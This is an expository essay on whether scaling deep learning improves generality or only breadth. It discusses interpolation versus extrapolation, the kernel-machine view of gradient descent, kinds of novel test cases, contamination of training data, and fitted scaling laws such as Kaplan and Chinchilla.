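# Does Scaling Deep Learning Add Generality, or Only Breadth?

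## What is meant by saying that AI scales in breadth but not in generality?

Deep learning is the branch of artificial intelligence behind today's chatbots, image generators and coding agents. Its practitioners choose a large adjustable formula and let a computer tune it on examples. For most of the past decade, they have improved their systems largely by using larger formulas, more examples and more computation. The systems now perform a very wide range of tasks. Some researchers take this widening range as a sign that the systems are getting better at dealing with the unfamiliar. Others think AI scales in breadth but not in generality, meaning that the systems have only become better at reproducing the patterns in an ever larger collection of examples, and so fail on sufficiently new problems much as they always did.

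### Networks, training and scale

The adjustable formula is a neural network. It takes in numbers that encode an input, such as the pixels of a photograph or the words of a question, and passes them through a series of layers. The simplest kind of layer turns a list of numbers $x$ into $\sigma(Wx+b)$. It multiplies $x$ by a table of weights $W$, adds a list of offsets $b$, and applies a fixed function $\sigma$, such as one that replaces every negative number with zero. The weights and offsets are the network's parameters, and the largest networks have hundreds of billions of them or more. The network's architecture, which engineers settle before training starts, is the set of computations it performs and their order. Most large language models use some version of the Transformer architecture.

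Training usually starts from random parameter values. The computer runs the network on a batch of examples and measures its error as a single number, the loss. It then calculates whether a small increase in each parameter would raise or lower the loss, and adjusts each one slightly in the direction that lowers it. This process, repeated many thousands of times, is called gradient descent. In a 2017 post, *The limitations of deep learning*, François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, compared the result to uncrumpling a ball of paper. Each layer makes one simple, smooth movement, and the whole sequence separates data that was folded together.

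A language model's first and largest training stage is pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a vast body of text. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A token given probability 1/2 adds about 0.69 to the sum, and one given probability 1/100 adds about 4.6. This stage produces a base model. Developers then usually add reinforcement learning (RL), which requires a way to score attempts but no worked answers. The model attempts tasks, a checker scores the attempts, and training makes the better-scoring behaviour more likely.

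A model's parameters normally stay fixed after training. The model can still learn a task from examples in its prompt (in-context learning) and write out intermediate reasoning (a chain of thought) before it answers.

Scaling such a system means increasing its parameters, training data or computation. The extra computation may go into pretraining, RL, or longer reasoning while the model is in use. People who disagree about "scaling" are sometimes talking about different kinds of scaling.

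### Why good test results need not carry over

A large enough network can memorise its training examples, so a low training loss doesn't show that it will do well on new ones. Developers therefore set aside a random part of the data before training, called the held-out data, and test the network on it.

All the examples come from a distribution $P$, on which the network's average error is $R_P$. The average error on held-out examples is an unbiased estimate of $R_P$, and it gets more precise as the test set grows. It is not an estimate of $R_Q$, the average error on some other distribution $Q$. If no kind of input is more than $B$ times as common under $Q$ as under $P$, then $R_Q \le B \cdot R_P$. But if $Q$ includes inputs that never occur under $P$, no finite $B$ exists, so this bound no longer applies. The network may still do well on those inputs, or it may classify a leopard-print sofa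 as a leopard, an example from Chollet's textbook *Deep Learning with Python*.

A toy case makes this concrete. Suppose a learner receives noisy measurements of $y = \sin x$, spread evenly over $x$ from $-\pi$ to $\pi$, which is one full wave. It fits a polynomial of degree five, a flexible curve with six parameters. With few points the fit wobbles. As points accumulate, it settles towards the polynomial with the smallest average squared error on the interval, roughly

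$$0.988x - 0.155x^3 + 0.00564x^5.$$

Inside the interval, this curve is never more than about 0.016 from the true value, and testing it on held-out points from the interval would confirm this. Outside the interval, the curve gives about 1.5 at $x = 3\pi/2$, where the sine is −1, and about 23 at $2\pi$, where the sine is 0. A million more measurements from the same interval would only bring the fitted value at $2\pi$ closer to 23.

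With perfect data, a higher-degree polynomial would help somewhat. The standard power series for the sine, cut off after the fifteenth power, is a fair stand-in for such a polynomial. It is within 0.1 of the true value at $2\pi$, but at $4\pi$ it gives about −9,100, when the true value is 0. Raising the degree moves the breakdown further out but can't prevent it, because every non-constant polynomial grows without limit, while the sine stays between −1 and 1.

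A learner that fits $A\sin(\omega x + \varphi)$ to the same measurements has only three parameters. If its estimate of the frequency $\omega$ is off by 0.001, that adds an error of at most about 0.1 at $x = 100$, some sixteen waves from the origin. This learner has the periodic rule, but it could not have got the rule from the measurements alone, since a function that follows the sine up to $\pi$ and is flat from there on fits them equally well. Any learner that goes beyond its data relies on some preference among the possible continuations, and here that preference came from the person who wrote down the formula. If the learner had instead chosen the periodic formula from a large set because it was the simplest that fitted, finding the rule would have been the learner's own achievement.

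Either kind of learner can have low error inside the interval. Which kind a large network resembles on a given task is an empirical question.

### Breadth and generality

Breadth is the range of tasks a system performs well, however it came to perform them. Generality is the ability to master tasks unlike those in training, with little new experience. The contrast follows Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), which separates skill at a task from efficiency in acquiring new skills. Chollet objected to most AI testing because developers can use unlimited data, or enough hand-coded knowledge, to raise a system's skill at a fixed task to any level without making it better at learning anything else. He adds in his textbook that, with near-infinite data, even nearest-neighbour search, which finds the most similar stored case and copies its answer, could play a video game at a superhuman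 level.

People tend to infer intelligence from skill because the inference works for humans. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong player must have used some general capacity to learn it. Strong play by a program built for chess doesn't justify the same inference.

Suppose two systems each score 90% on the same hundred tasks. The first trained on a million examples of each task. The second trained on ten of the tasks and then learned each of the other ninety from five examples. The two have equal breadth on this test, but the second has far more generality.

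Chollet also grades generalization by how far it reaches. Local generalization covers new cases from a known distribution, such as unseen photographs of cats and dogs. Broad generalization covers situations within one domain that the designers did not foresee, such as a household robot making coffee in a stranger's kitchen. Extreme generalization covers entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones. Chollet reserves the word "generality" for extreme generalization across the tasks and domains of human experience, and he concedes that this human-centered standard is "general" only in a limited sense. He asks whether a task is new to the developers as well as to the system. If the developers knew the tasks beforehand, they could have prepared the system for them, and the test may measure their foresight. By this standard, trying a game-playing program on unseen levels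 of a familiar game tests only local generalization.

For language models, it matters a good deal whether a measure of learning counts the pretraining text. In the textbook, Chollet describes intelligence as a conversion ratio from the information a system has had (past experience plus built-in knowledge) to the range of new situations it can handle. Suppose a model learns an unfamiliar task from three examples in its prompt. By Chollet's ratio, its vast pretraining text counts against it. By the definition of generality given above, only the three examples count as new experience. So a model could gain generality through scaling and still be a very inefficient learner over its whole history. Disputes about scaling often confuse these two measures.

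Not everyone accepts that intelligence is skill-acquisition efficiency. In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue that discusses Chollet's definition, one speaker doubts that the intuitive notion of intelligence reduces to such efficiency, but grants that the efficiency is one manifestation of intelligence. The question about scaling is whether this efficiency grows, which does not depend on whether we call it intelligence.

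### Three claims in one

The critics' position bundles together at least three claims, and evidence against one may leave another standing.

The fit claim is that scaling only lowers error on data like the training data. The degree-five polynomial behaves this way as the number of measurements grows. To test the claim on a real model, researchers would keep the mixture of training data fixed, increase the model's size and computation, and measure success on a kind of task that the mixture lacks. Flat success on that task while held-out loss kept falling would support the claim, and a steady rise in success would count against it.

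In practice developers change the mixture, and each generation of models tends to see more subjects, languages and types of problem, so test scores could climb even if the fit claim were true. This leads to the coverage claim, which is that success on new tasks grows only because training comes to include more kinds of task. The polynomial learner gets the value at $2\pi$ right once someone supplies measurements from around $2\pi$ and a curve flexible enough to follow them. Chollet describes something similar in the textbook, where he estimates that over 25,000 people are employed full time to review language models' failures and write better answers. He compares this to whack-a-mole, because each failing prompt is patched while the underlying weakness remains. A good test of the coverage claim is to delete a kind of task and its near relatives from the training data, then retrain models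 of several sizes. The claim gains support if the larger models lose their advantage on that task, and is weakened if they keep it.

The coverage claim needs a narrow reading, however, because a learner can become more general by training on varied tasks. A learner trained on hundreds of different waves might pick up the idea of periodicity and apply it to a signal unlike any of them. The wider range of training tasks would have caused that success, but it would be a gain in generality, which is the opposite of what the critics mean. The claim supports the critics only if the supposedly new task, or a close relative of it, was included in training.

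The ceiling claim is that architecture and training method set a limit on generality that scale cannot move, just as no polynomial of any degree can follow a sine wave forever. Chollet argues bluntly in his textbook that a trained network is a static database that interpolates between stored patterns, and that more layers or data will not enable it to assemble a new program on the spot. The claim would be supported by a class of tasks on which success levels off at the same point through several tenfold increases in scale, while a system of a different design and no greater size gets past that point. It would be weakened if scaling alone took the same architecture and training method past a limit that a critic had named in advance.

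The words "in advance" matter because models have passed supposed limits before. In the 2017 post, Chollet judged that no amount of data would let a deep-learning model turn a product description into its codebase. Coding agents now do this routinely. A defender of the ceiling claim can answer that the training method has since changed, with RL and long chains of thought, and that the limit on the older method still stands. This is fair, but the claim then covers only a method that the leading developers no longer use on its own. Chollet's own view has changed along these lines. When OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did well in late 2024 on ARC-AGI, his set of puzzles designed to be unfamiliar, he saw "signs of genuine fluid intelligence" and credited adaptation during the test, not larger pretraining.

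### Who holds what now

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, another critic, called the November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis, by the mathematician Levent Alpöge working with Anthropic's model Claude, "truly, genuinely amazing". But in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (2026), he doubts that the approach is general and likens it to Deep Blue's 1997 chess victory. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, objects to models that stop learning once training ends. He does not object to computation itself, and argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that general methods that exploit it win in the long run. He now puts language models at roughly a quarter of intelligence, according to *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sequoia Capital's podcast page about his new company.

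Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, defends scaling. The AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to carry over to anything with a definite test, a prospect he finds alarming (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). The journalist Garrison Lovely responds to repeated reports that progress has stalled with the more limited claim that nobody knows when improvement will stop (*Why Deep Learning Hasn’t Hit a Wall*, 2026). The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argues in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) that researchers still lack adequate methods for measuring machine cognition.

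## Can interpolation be told apart from transfer to a new domain?

With one input variable, it is easy to see where a learner's data stops. The polynomial in the sine example was fitted to measurements from −π to π, so any prediction outside that range was extrapolation. The boundary is harder to see for a photograph, which has thousands of input variables, or a page of text, which has no obvious coordinates. So the criticism that networks "only interpolate" means little until someone specifies which new cases count as lying between the old ones.

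### The convex hull

The usual geometric answer relies on the convex hull of the training points. In a plane, this is the region inside a rubber band stretched around them. In any number of dimensions, it consists of all the weighted averages $\sum_i \lambda_i x_i$ of the training points $x_i$, where the weights $\lambda_i$ are non-negative and add up to 1. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, count a new point as interpolated if it lies in the hull and as extrapolated if it doesn't. (Statisticians also use "interpolation" for fitting the training data exactly, the subject of *Interpolation in Statistical Learning, or, Memorizing the Training Data* (2024). That is a separate matter.)

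By the hull definition, interpolation almost never happens when there are many variables, because nearly all of a high-dimensional region lies close to its boundary. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) gives the same reason. In a 100-dimensional ball, 99.4% of the volume is in the outermost 5% of the radius. A new point is therefore almost certain to be near the surface, where only an enormous number of training points would surround it.

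Balestriero and colleagues cite a 1988 theorem by Bárány and Füredi on how many training points are needed for their convex hull to be likely to contain a new point. As they state it, for $N$ training points spread uniformly over a $d$-dimensional ball, the probability that a new point lies in the hull tends to 1 as $d$ grows if $N$ is above $2^{d/2}/d$, and to 0 if $N$ is below it. This threshold is about 671,000 points for $d = 50$ and $1.1 \times 10^{13}$ for $d = 100$.

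But Bárány and Füredi's threshold is for at least one of the $N$ points to lie inside the hull of the others, which takes far fewer points than enclosing a particular new one. As a rough calculation, in a ball of radius 1, the hull reaches out to about the distance $r$ at which a flat cut leaves one training point on its far side. The far side holds roughly a fraction $(1-r^2)^{d/2}$ of the volume, so $N(1-r^2)^{d/2} \approx 1$. About $Nr^d$ of the points lie within distance $r$ of the centre. At the threshold, $Nr^d \approx 1$ too, which gives $r^2 = 1/2$ and $N \approx 2^{d/2}$. A typical new point, however, lies at about $r = 1 - 1/d$, where $1 - r^2 \approx 2/d$, so enclosing it takes about $(d/2)^{d/2}$ points.

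*A note on volume thresholds for random polytopes* (Chakraborti, Tkocz and Vritsiou, 2020) cites a proof by Pivovarov that the threshold for a new point in a ball grows like $d^{d/2}$, up to small corrections in the exponent. That is about $3 \times 10^{42}$ points for $d = 50$ and $10^{100}$ for $d = 100$. For a solid cube the threshold is lower, about $2.14^d$, or $3 \times 10^{16}$ and $10^{33}$ points for the same two dimensions. So the misquoted theorem understates the case made by Balestriero and colleagues.

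Balestriero and colleagues also tested real images, which don't fill a ball evenly. They passed ImageNet photographs through a trained image network, which turns each photograph into 512 numbers, and kept a random selection of those numbers. With 10 numbers, 90% of the test images fell inside the hull of a million training images. With 20, the share fell to 26%, and with 30, to 1%. Networks still classify such images well, so the researchers concluded that hull membership is a poor guide to generalization.

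That conclusion holds up, but it doesn't show that models transfer to new domains. The test images were of the same kinds as the training images, so "extrapolation" here includes recognising another ordinary photograph of a cat. The hull also contains images from outside the domain. For example, the pixel-by-pixel average of two handwritten digits from the training set is inside the hull by definition, but usually isn't a digit.

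A model can also give accurate answers outside its training region. *Into the danger zone* (2026) proves that, for certain smooth functions of very many variables, the error beyond the sampled region can shrink steadily as the approximation gains terms. One of its main theorems requires knowing in advance how strongly the function depends on each variable, much as someone had to supply the sine learner with a periodic formula.

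### Interpolation on a learned surface

Chollet uses a different sense of interpolation in *Deep Learning with Python*, based on the manifold hypothesis that natural data lie on a surface with far fewer dimensions than the space that encodes them. A small greyscale image might have 784 pixels, but almost no setting of those pixels looks like a handwritten digit. The settings that do look like digits form a connected surface, along which one digit can change smoothly into another through images that all look like digits. In his account, a network learns an approximation of this surface and interpolates by relating a new digit to its neighbours there. This works only where training examples cover the surface densely, so it yields only local generalization.

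The hull results don't apply to this version of interpolation. No point in a set of points on a circle lies in the hull of the others, yet each lies between two neighbours when measured along the circle. Balestriero and colleagues ran a many-dimensional version, with data from a single bent line, and new points still fell outside the hull. They took this as evidence that low-dimensional structure in the data doesn't make new points interpolations. That is right if one measures in the surrounding space, but Chollet measures along the surface the data lie on.

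Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, tried to recover such a surface from image classifiers whose last hidden layer had 128 neurons. Bonnasse-Gahot trained a second network, an autoencoder, to compress those 128 activities into a few numbers and reconstruct them, then fed the reconstructions back into the unchanged classifier to see whether it still worked. Four to eight numbers were enough to preserve the classifier's accuracy, and in that small space the vast majority of test images lay inside the hull of the training images. Better classifiers needed fewer dimensions.

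*Over-parameterization* (2022), by contrast, reports that image classification still requires significant extrapolation in a learned space of 64 dimensions. These findings are compatible, because new points become much less likely to fall inside the convex hull of the training data as dimensions are added. The two camps disagree mainly about how many dimensions they think matter.

A harder problem with the manifold version is that training produces the surface. The autoencoder assigns a position to every input, however strange. A network that mistakes a leopard-print sofa for a leopard has presumably placed it among the leopards, perhaps well inside the hull. The sofa's position shows how the network treats it, but not whether the training data contained sofas.

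Successes raise the opposite difficulty, because they can be redescribed as interpolation. Suppose a learner of the sine wave first subtracts whole periods from $x$. It then treats $x = 100$ as about −0.53, which lies between training points. One could call that interpolation on a learned surface, but this learner has found the periodic rule, which the polynomial lacked. If every success counts as interpolation on some surface, no success could count against the claim that networks only interpolate.

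The claim that a network interpolates can be tested if researchers define the surface and a measure of distance using only the training data, then predict which new inputs the network will get wrong before checking. Bonnasse-Gahot's work comes close to this. It found that an input's nearness to training examples predicted accuracy better than whether the input lay inside the hull of the training data, and that this relationship was stronger in better classifiers. This is decent evidence that ordinary image classifiers interpolate in Chollet's sense. But the test images came from the same collections as the training images, so the work doesn't establish whether the same holds for new kinds of image or for language models.

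### Are networks just comparing new cases with old ones?

Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, offers what looks like a general proof that they are. A kernel machine stores training examples and answers a query $x$ with a weighted sum over them,

$$y(x) = \sum_i a_i K(x, x_i) + b,$$

where the kernel $K$ measures how similar $x$ is to the stored example $x_i$.

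The proof is short. Let the steps of gradient descent become infinitely small, so that the parameters $w$ change smoothly over time according to $dw/dt = -\nabla_w L$, where $L$ is the loss. The network's output for $x$ changes along with them, and by the chain rule

$$\frac{dy(x)}{dt} = -\sum_i \frac{\partial L}{\partial y_i}\, \nabla_w y(x) \cdot \nabla_w y(x_i).$$

Each training example pushes the parameters in the direction that reduces its own error. That push alters the answer for $x$ to the extent that the two outputs depend on the same parameters in the same way, which is what the dot product measures. Adding up these pushes over the whole of training gives the kernel-machine formula, with

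$$K(x, x') = \int \nabla_w y(x) \cdot \nabla_w y(x')\, dt.$$

Here $b$ is the output of the untrained network and $a_i$ is an average of $-\partial L/\partial y_i$ over training. Domingos infers that deep networks essentially memorise their data and match queries against it, and that this explains why they can fail so quickly as inputs move away from the nearest training example.

The mathematics supports much less than that. In an ordinary kernel machine, the weights $a_i$ are the same for every query. In Domingos's version they change with the query, as he acknowledges, and the kernel depends on the whole course of training, so the data help determine what counts as similar. Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022), in *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, point out that the exact kernel machine is the network's rate of change at each moment. They also extend the theorem to steps of finite size,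 which adds an error term that grows with the squares of the step sizes.

Inputs can be similar in this sense without being near each other. Domingos gives the example of the crests of a sine wave, which count as similar however far apart they are. For the learner that fits $A\sin(\omega x + \varphi)$, the gradient with respect to $(A, \omega, \varphi)$ is $(1, 0, 0)$ at every crest, so a measurement at one crest affects the learner's predictions at every crest. Gradient descent can train this learner, so the theorem applies to it, yet the learner still predicts correctly many waves beyond its data. The theorem also applies to the polynomial, so we can't use it to determine which of the two learners a large network resembles.

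Courtois and colleagues tested whether training finds a far-reaching notion of similarity in practice. Their networks received a row of 128 positions, some of them marked, and had to fill in the stretches between the first mark and the second, the third and the fourth, and so on. The exact rule is to count the marks so far and fill whenever the count is odd. The networks were trained on 10,000 rows with ten marks each. One network, hand-designed so that it could express the rule, then had an error of about $10^{-7}$ on 100,000 rows with twenty marks.

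Small changes to the design ruined this. Altering the width of one filter stopped the network from learning the rule at all. Adding layers gave an approximate solution, whose error rose from about $10^{-3}$ on ten marks to $10^{-2}$ on twenty. In a two-dimensional version with a standard image network, the fit was 99.8% on ordinary test shapes but 51% on one much more convoluted shape.

Courtois and colleagues read all this as support for Domingos because, as they rightly note, nothing guarantees that a network will find the rule. But their success with twenty marks shows that gradient descent can find one. The network was small and its designers already knew the answer, so we can't infer much from this result about how often that happens.

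### Six ways for a case to be new

Neither geometry nor the kernel theorem gives a usable way to separate interpolation from transfer, so it helps to ask in what respect a case is new. In *Beyond the Training Distribution*, Voigt, Habeck and Giesen (2026) distinguish density generalization, where training covered every kind of test case but with different frequencies, from support generalization, where the test cases lie in regions that training never covered. This distinction can be refined into a rough series of ordered levels.

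1. New examples of a known kind. A digit recogniser reads a 7 that it has never seen, by a writer much like the others. Held-out data test this well, provided that the tester knows that no copy of the image slipped into training.

2. Known kinds in unfamiliar proportions. Suppose 1% of the patients in a diagnostic system's training data had a disease, and a specialist ward then uses it on patients of whom half have it. If the patients are otherwise alike, the bound from the first section applies with $B = 50$, so an error rate of 0.1% could become 5% at worst. Nobody can work out $B$ without the training frequencies.

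3. New combinations of known parts. *Deep Learning with Python* has the example of asking a language model how to sort a list in Python and telling it to answer like a pirate. A thousand topics and a thousand styles make a million pairs, and a model could know every topic and every style while having seen few of the pairs. Whether this pair is new depends on whether anyone has put a piratical Python tutorial on the web.

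4. Longer or deeper cases. The rows with twenty marks are an example, and they count as longer only because we know that training stopped at ten.

5. New rules. In the Monty Hall puzzle, a contestant picks one of three doors, and a host who knows where the prize is opens another door with nothing behind it. Switching to the remaining door wins two times in three. If the host instead opens a door at random and it happens to be empty, switching wins only half the time. Someone who has memorised "always switch, it's two in three" will get this wrong. But plenty of people have written about the random host as well, so a correct answer may also come from memory.

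6. New domains. Imagine a model whose training text contains no chemistry, which then gets a short chemistry primer and a set of problems. Solving them would show that it can learn an unfamiliar subject. To show transfer from physics in particular, one would also need a second model, trained on the same amount of text but without the physics, that learns chemistry less well from the same primer. Both tests require control over what went into training.

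Higher rungs aren't always harder, and the same question can be on different rungs for different models. For example, adding two thirty-digit numbers is a longer case for a model whose training examples stopped at twenty digits, but not for one whose examples went up to forty.

### Working around unknown training data

Outsiders can't confidently place a question on this ladder for the leading models, because developers mostly keep their training data secret. Voigt and colleagues note that the data is often secret even for models whose parameters anyone can download. They also cite findings of severe overlap between training data and two popular tests of programming ability. Developers can search their own data, but copies of a question are much easier to find than variants, such as the same puzzle in another language or with a different story.

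Researchers can get around this problem by training a model from scratch on data they control. Voigt and colleagues did this with small models that write arithmetic programs, so they could measure how far each test program was from the nearest training program. The deletion test for the coverage claim is another example of this approach. However, few groups can afford to train a model near the size of the leading ones, and findings from a small model trained on an artificial language may not hold for a large model trained on most of the web.

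Researchers can instead alter a problem that was almost certainly in the model's training data. Chollet recalls that, for a few months after its release, ChatGPT would answer that ten kilos of steel weigh the same as one kilo of feathers, because the web is full of the trick question with one kilo of each. Such a failure suggests that the model lacks the general rule, even if nobody has seen the training data, as long as the altered problem is no harder than the original. Success is less informative, because the model may have learned the general rule or may have been trained on the variant. Altered problems also become less useful once they are public, since developers can train on them.

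The remaining option is to make new problems, either by using questions written after a model's training data were collected or by keeping a test set private, as the makers of the ARC-AGI puzzles do. This protects against a model having already seen the answers. But new problems can still be of a familiar kind. A programming contest held last week may well reuse a technique from ten years ago. Voigt and colleagues point out that nobody can measure how far such a problem is from the training data without having that data. Test makers can try to design problems that share as little as possible with published material, but they still have to guess what the model has seen.

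## What do scaling laws measure?

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's loss to its size, the amount of training data or the computation used to train it. These formulas give the most precise measurements available of the effect of scale. Defenders of scaling can point out that loss has fallen smoothly as scale has grown by many orders of magnitude, but critics can reply that this shows only how closely a network fits its data.

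### The fitted formulas

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained Transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens of web text. (Their count leaves out the parameters that encode words and positions.) When data and training time did not hold a model back, its loss followed a power law in the number of parameters $N$:

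$$L(N) = \left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{0.076},$$

where $N_c$ is a fitted constant. In a power law, each doubling of $N$ multiplies the loss by the same factor, here about 0.95. They found similar laws for data, with an exponent of 0.095, and for computation, with an exponent of 0.050. Ten times the data therefore lowers the loss of a large enough model by about 20%, and ten times the computation, spent in the best way, lowers it by about 11%.

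If these formulas held forever, the loss would approach zero. It can't, as Kaplan and colleagues noted, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and fitted a formula with a floor:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}.$$

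Here $D$ is the number of training tokens. The first term, $E$, is the irreducible loss. Even a predictor that assigned every possible next token its true probability would have this loss, because many words could follow "She was born in". The second term is the extra loss that arises because even the best possible network with $N$ parameters is too small to represent those probabilities exactly. The third is the extra loss from training on a finite sample for a finite number of steps.

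Hoffmann and colleagues tested their results by training Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on 1.4 trillion tokens. For this model, the formula gives a loss of $1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 \approx 1.94$. With ten times the parameters and ten times the tokens, which takes about a hundred times the computation, it gives $1.69 + 0.038 + 0.086 \approx 1.81$. The typical probability that the model assigns to the correct token (the geometric mean) therefore rises from 14.4% to 16.3%, compared with 18.5% for a perfect predictor.

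These constants were inaccurate. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at the research organisation Epoch AI reconstructed 240 of the original data points from a published graph and found that the formula fitted them poorly. Hoffmann and colleagues had rounded one exponent too coarsely, and their fitting program had stopped too early because it averaged the errors instead of summing them. The corrected fit puts the floor at 1.8172, with a size term of $482.01/N^{0.3478}$ and a data term of $2085.43/D^{0.3658}$.

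| Constants | Parameters | Tokens | Floor | Size term | Data term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.69 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.69 | 0.038 | 0.086 | 1.81 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.82 | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.97 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.82 | 0.037 | 0.032 | 1.89 |

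The two estimates of the floor differ by about 0.13, roughly the drop in loss that the original formula predicts from a hundredfold increase in computation. Nobody can observe the floor directly, so claims about how much avoidable loss remains depend heavily on the fit.

The two teams also gave developers conflicting advice. For ten times the computation, Kaplan and colleagues' results implied a model about 5.5 times larger and only 1.8 times the data. Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing both by the same factor, and their model, Chinchilla, outperformed Gopher, which was four times larger and trained with the same computation. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) reports that later researchers traced the conflict to details such as which parameters to count and how carefully to tune the training settings. So a smooth curve over several orders of magnitude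 can still mislead people who extrapolate from it.

### Scaling as finer approximation

Why would loss follow a power law at all? Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, start from a simple approximation problem. Suppose a learner has to approximate a smooth function of $d$ variables, each between 0 and 1. It cuts the $d$-dimensional cube into $N$ smaller cubes of side $s$, so that $N = s^{-d}$, and fits a flat patch in each. A smooth function departs from a flat patch by an amount proportional to $s^2$. The squared error is then proportional to $s^4$, which gives

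$$L \propto N^{-4/d}.$$

A network whose units replace negative numbers with zero also computes a function made of flat patches. Sharma and Kaplan therefore conjecture that networks behave the same way, with $d$ as the dimension of the learned surface the data lie on. The same exponent applies to the loss used for language models, after subtracting its lowest achievable value.

This theory explains why progress is slow and steady. Halving the width of the patches takes $2^d$ times as many parameters, or about a trillion times as many if $d = 40$. The exponent would then be 0.1, so each tenfold increase in parameters would remove about 21% of the remaining avoidable loss.

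Sharma and Kaplan tested the theory by training networks to imitate small random networks with between 2 and 19 inputs, and the exponents followed $4/d$ closely. Language models fit less well. Their exponent of 0.076 implies a dimension of about 53, but Sharma and Kaplan measured at least 90, for which the theory's typical exponent is at most 0.044. The theory sets only a minimum for the exponent, so these results don't contradict it. The gap may exist because the target has a simple structure. If the target is a sum of functions of separate groups of variables, a network that learns this structure needs to cover only the largest group finely, and would be using a regularity in the target as well as filling in between neighbours.

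*Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) extends this account to data and distinguishes two kinds of scaling. In resolution-limited scaling, either data or parameters limit performance, and adding more of the scarce one lets the network resolve the surface more finely. The exponent depends on the data and is usually between 0 and 1. In variance-limited scaling, the plentiful resource grows while the scarce one stays fixed. The loss then approaches a limit, and its distance from that limit shrinks in proportion to $1/D$ for data (or to one over the network's width), whatever the data are like. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) notes that resolution-limited scaling better describes recent progress, because developers have kept increasing both data and parameters.

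The resolution-limited argument for scaling with data depends on the distance between a test point and its nearest training example. As the number of examples $D$ on a $d$-dimensional surface grows, this distance shrinks in proportion to $D^{-1/d}$. A smooth function can't change much over a short distance, so the bound on the error shrinks too. But Bahri and colleagues assume that the training and test points come from the same surface. If a test point lies at a distance $r$ from that surface, no training example can be nearer than $r$, and the bound stops improving. The network may still answer correctly, but the theory gives no reason to expect that it will.

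### Scaling as a growing list of skills

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, explain the same curves differently. They suppose that prediction depends on many separate skills and pieces of knowledge, each of which a network either has or lacks. Training acquires them in order of how often they are useful. If the $k$-th skill helps on a fraction $p_k \propto k^{-(\alpha+1)}$ of examples, a network that has learned the first $n$ skills has an avoidable loss of

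$$\sum_{k>n} p_k \propto n^{-\alpha}.$$

If each skill takes up the same number of parameters, $n$ is proportional to $N$ and the loss falls as $N^{-\alpha}$. If learning a skill takes $\tau$ examples of its use, a model trained on $D$ examples learns every skill for which $D p_k \ge \tau$, and the loss falls as $D^{-\alpha/(\alpha+1)}$. The curve is smooth because it averages over many small jumps.

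To show that this can happen, Michaud and colleagues built a dataset with 500 subtasks, some much more common than others. Each input contained a marker for the subtask and a string of 100 random bits. The network had to determine whether the sum of three particular bits was odd or even, with a different set of three for each subtask. As the researchers added data or parameters, the average loss followed a power law, while individual subtasks went fairly abruptly from unsolved to solved, roughly from most to least common.

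The pattern was less clear in real language models. In a family of models from 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters, the loss on some tokens dropped suddenly at a particular size, but the loss on most tokens fell at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues suggest that several skills contribute to predicting those tokens. They concede that it might be simpler to treat learning as smooth throughout, and say that their assumption that learning is discrete is probably their riskiest.

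*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* also tried to list the skills of its smallest model by grouping tokens whose errors would change the model's parameters in similar ways. One group, for example, involved continuing a sequence of numbers. The theory predicts that group size falls as a power of rank, with an exponent of about −1.08. The measured exponent was −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. This agreement is weak evidence for the theory, because the measurement is consistent with any $\alpha$ from about 0.04 to 0.44. A tenfold larger model would remove 9% of the avoidable loss at the low end of that range and 64% at the high end.

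The theory also predicts the exponent for data from the exponent for parameters. Kaplan and colleagues measured 0.076 for parameters, which implies 0.071 for data, but they measured 0.095. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) notes that the theory's exponent for the number of training steps is similarly low. Its alternative "domino" model predicts equal exponents for parameters and steps, which seems closer to published results.

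### Rare and absent skills

The two accounts differ on how models learn material that is rare in training. In the smooth account, a rare kind of text lies on a thinly covered part of the surface, where accuracy improves gradually. If it has a thousandth as many examples as a common kind, and the exponent for data is 0.095, its avoidable loss should be about 1.9 times as high. In the discrete account, a model gets nothing from a skill until it has seen enough examples of it. If a skill takes 1,000 examples to learn and helps with one token in a billion, a model would lack it until training reached about a trillion tokens, and would then acquire it fairly quickly.

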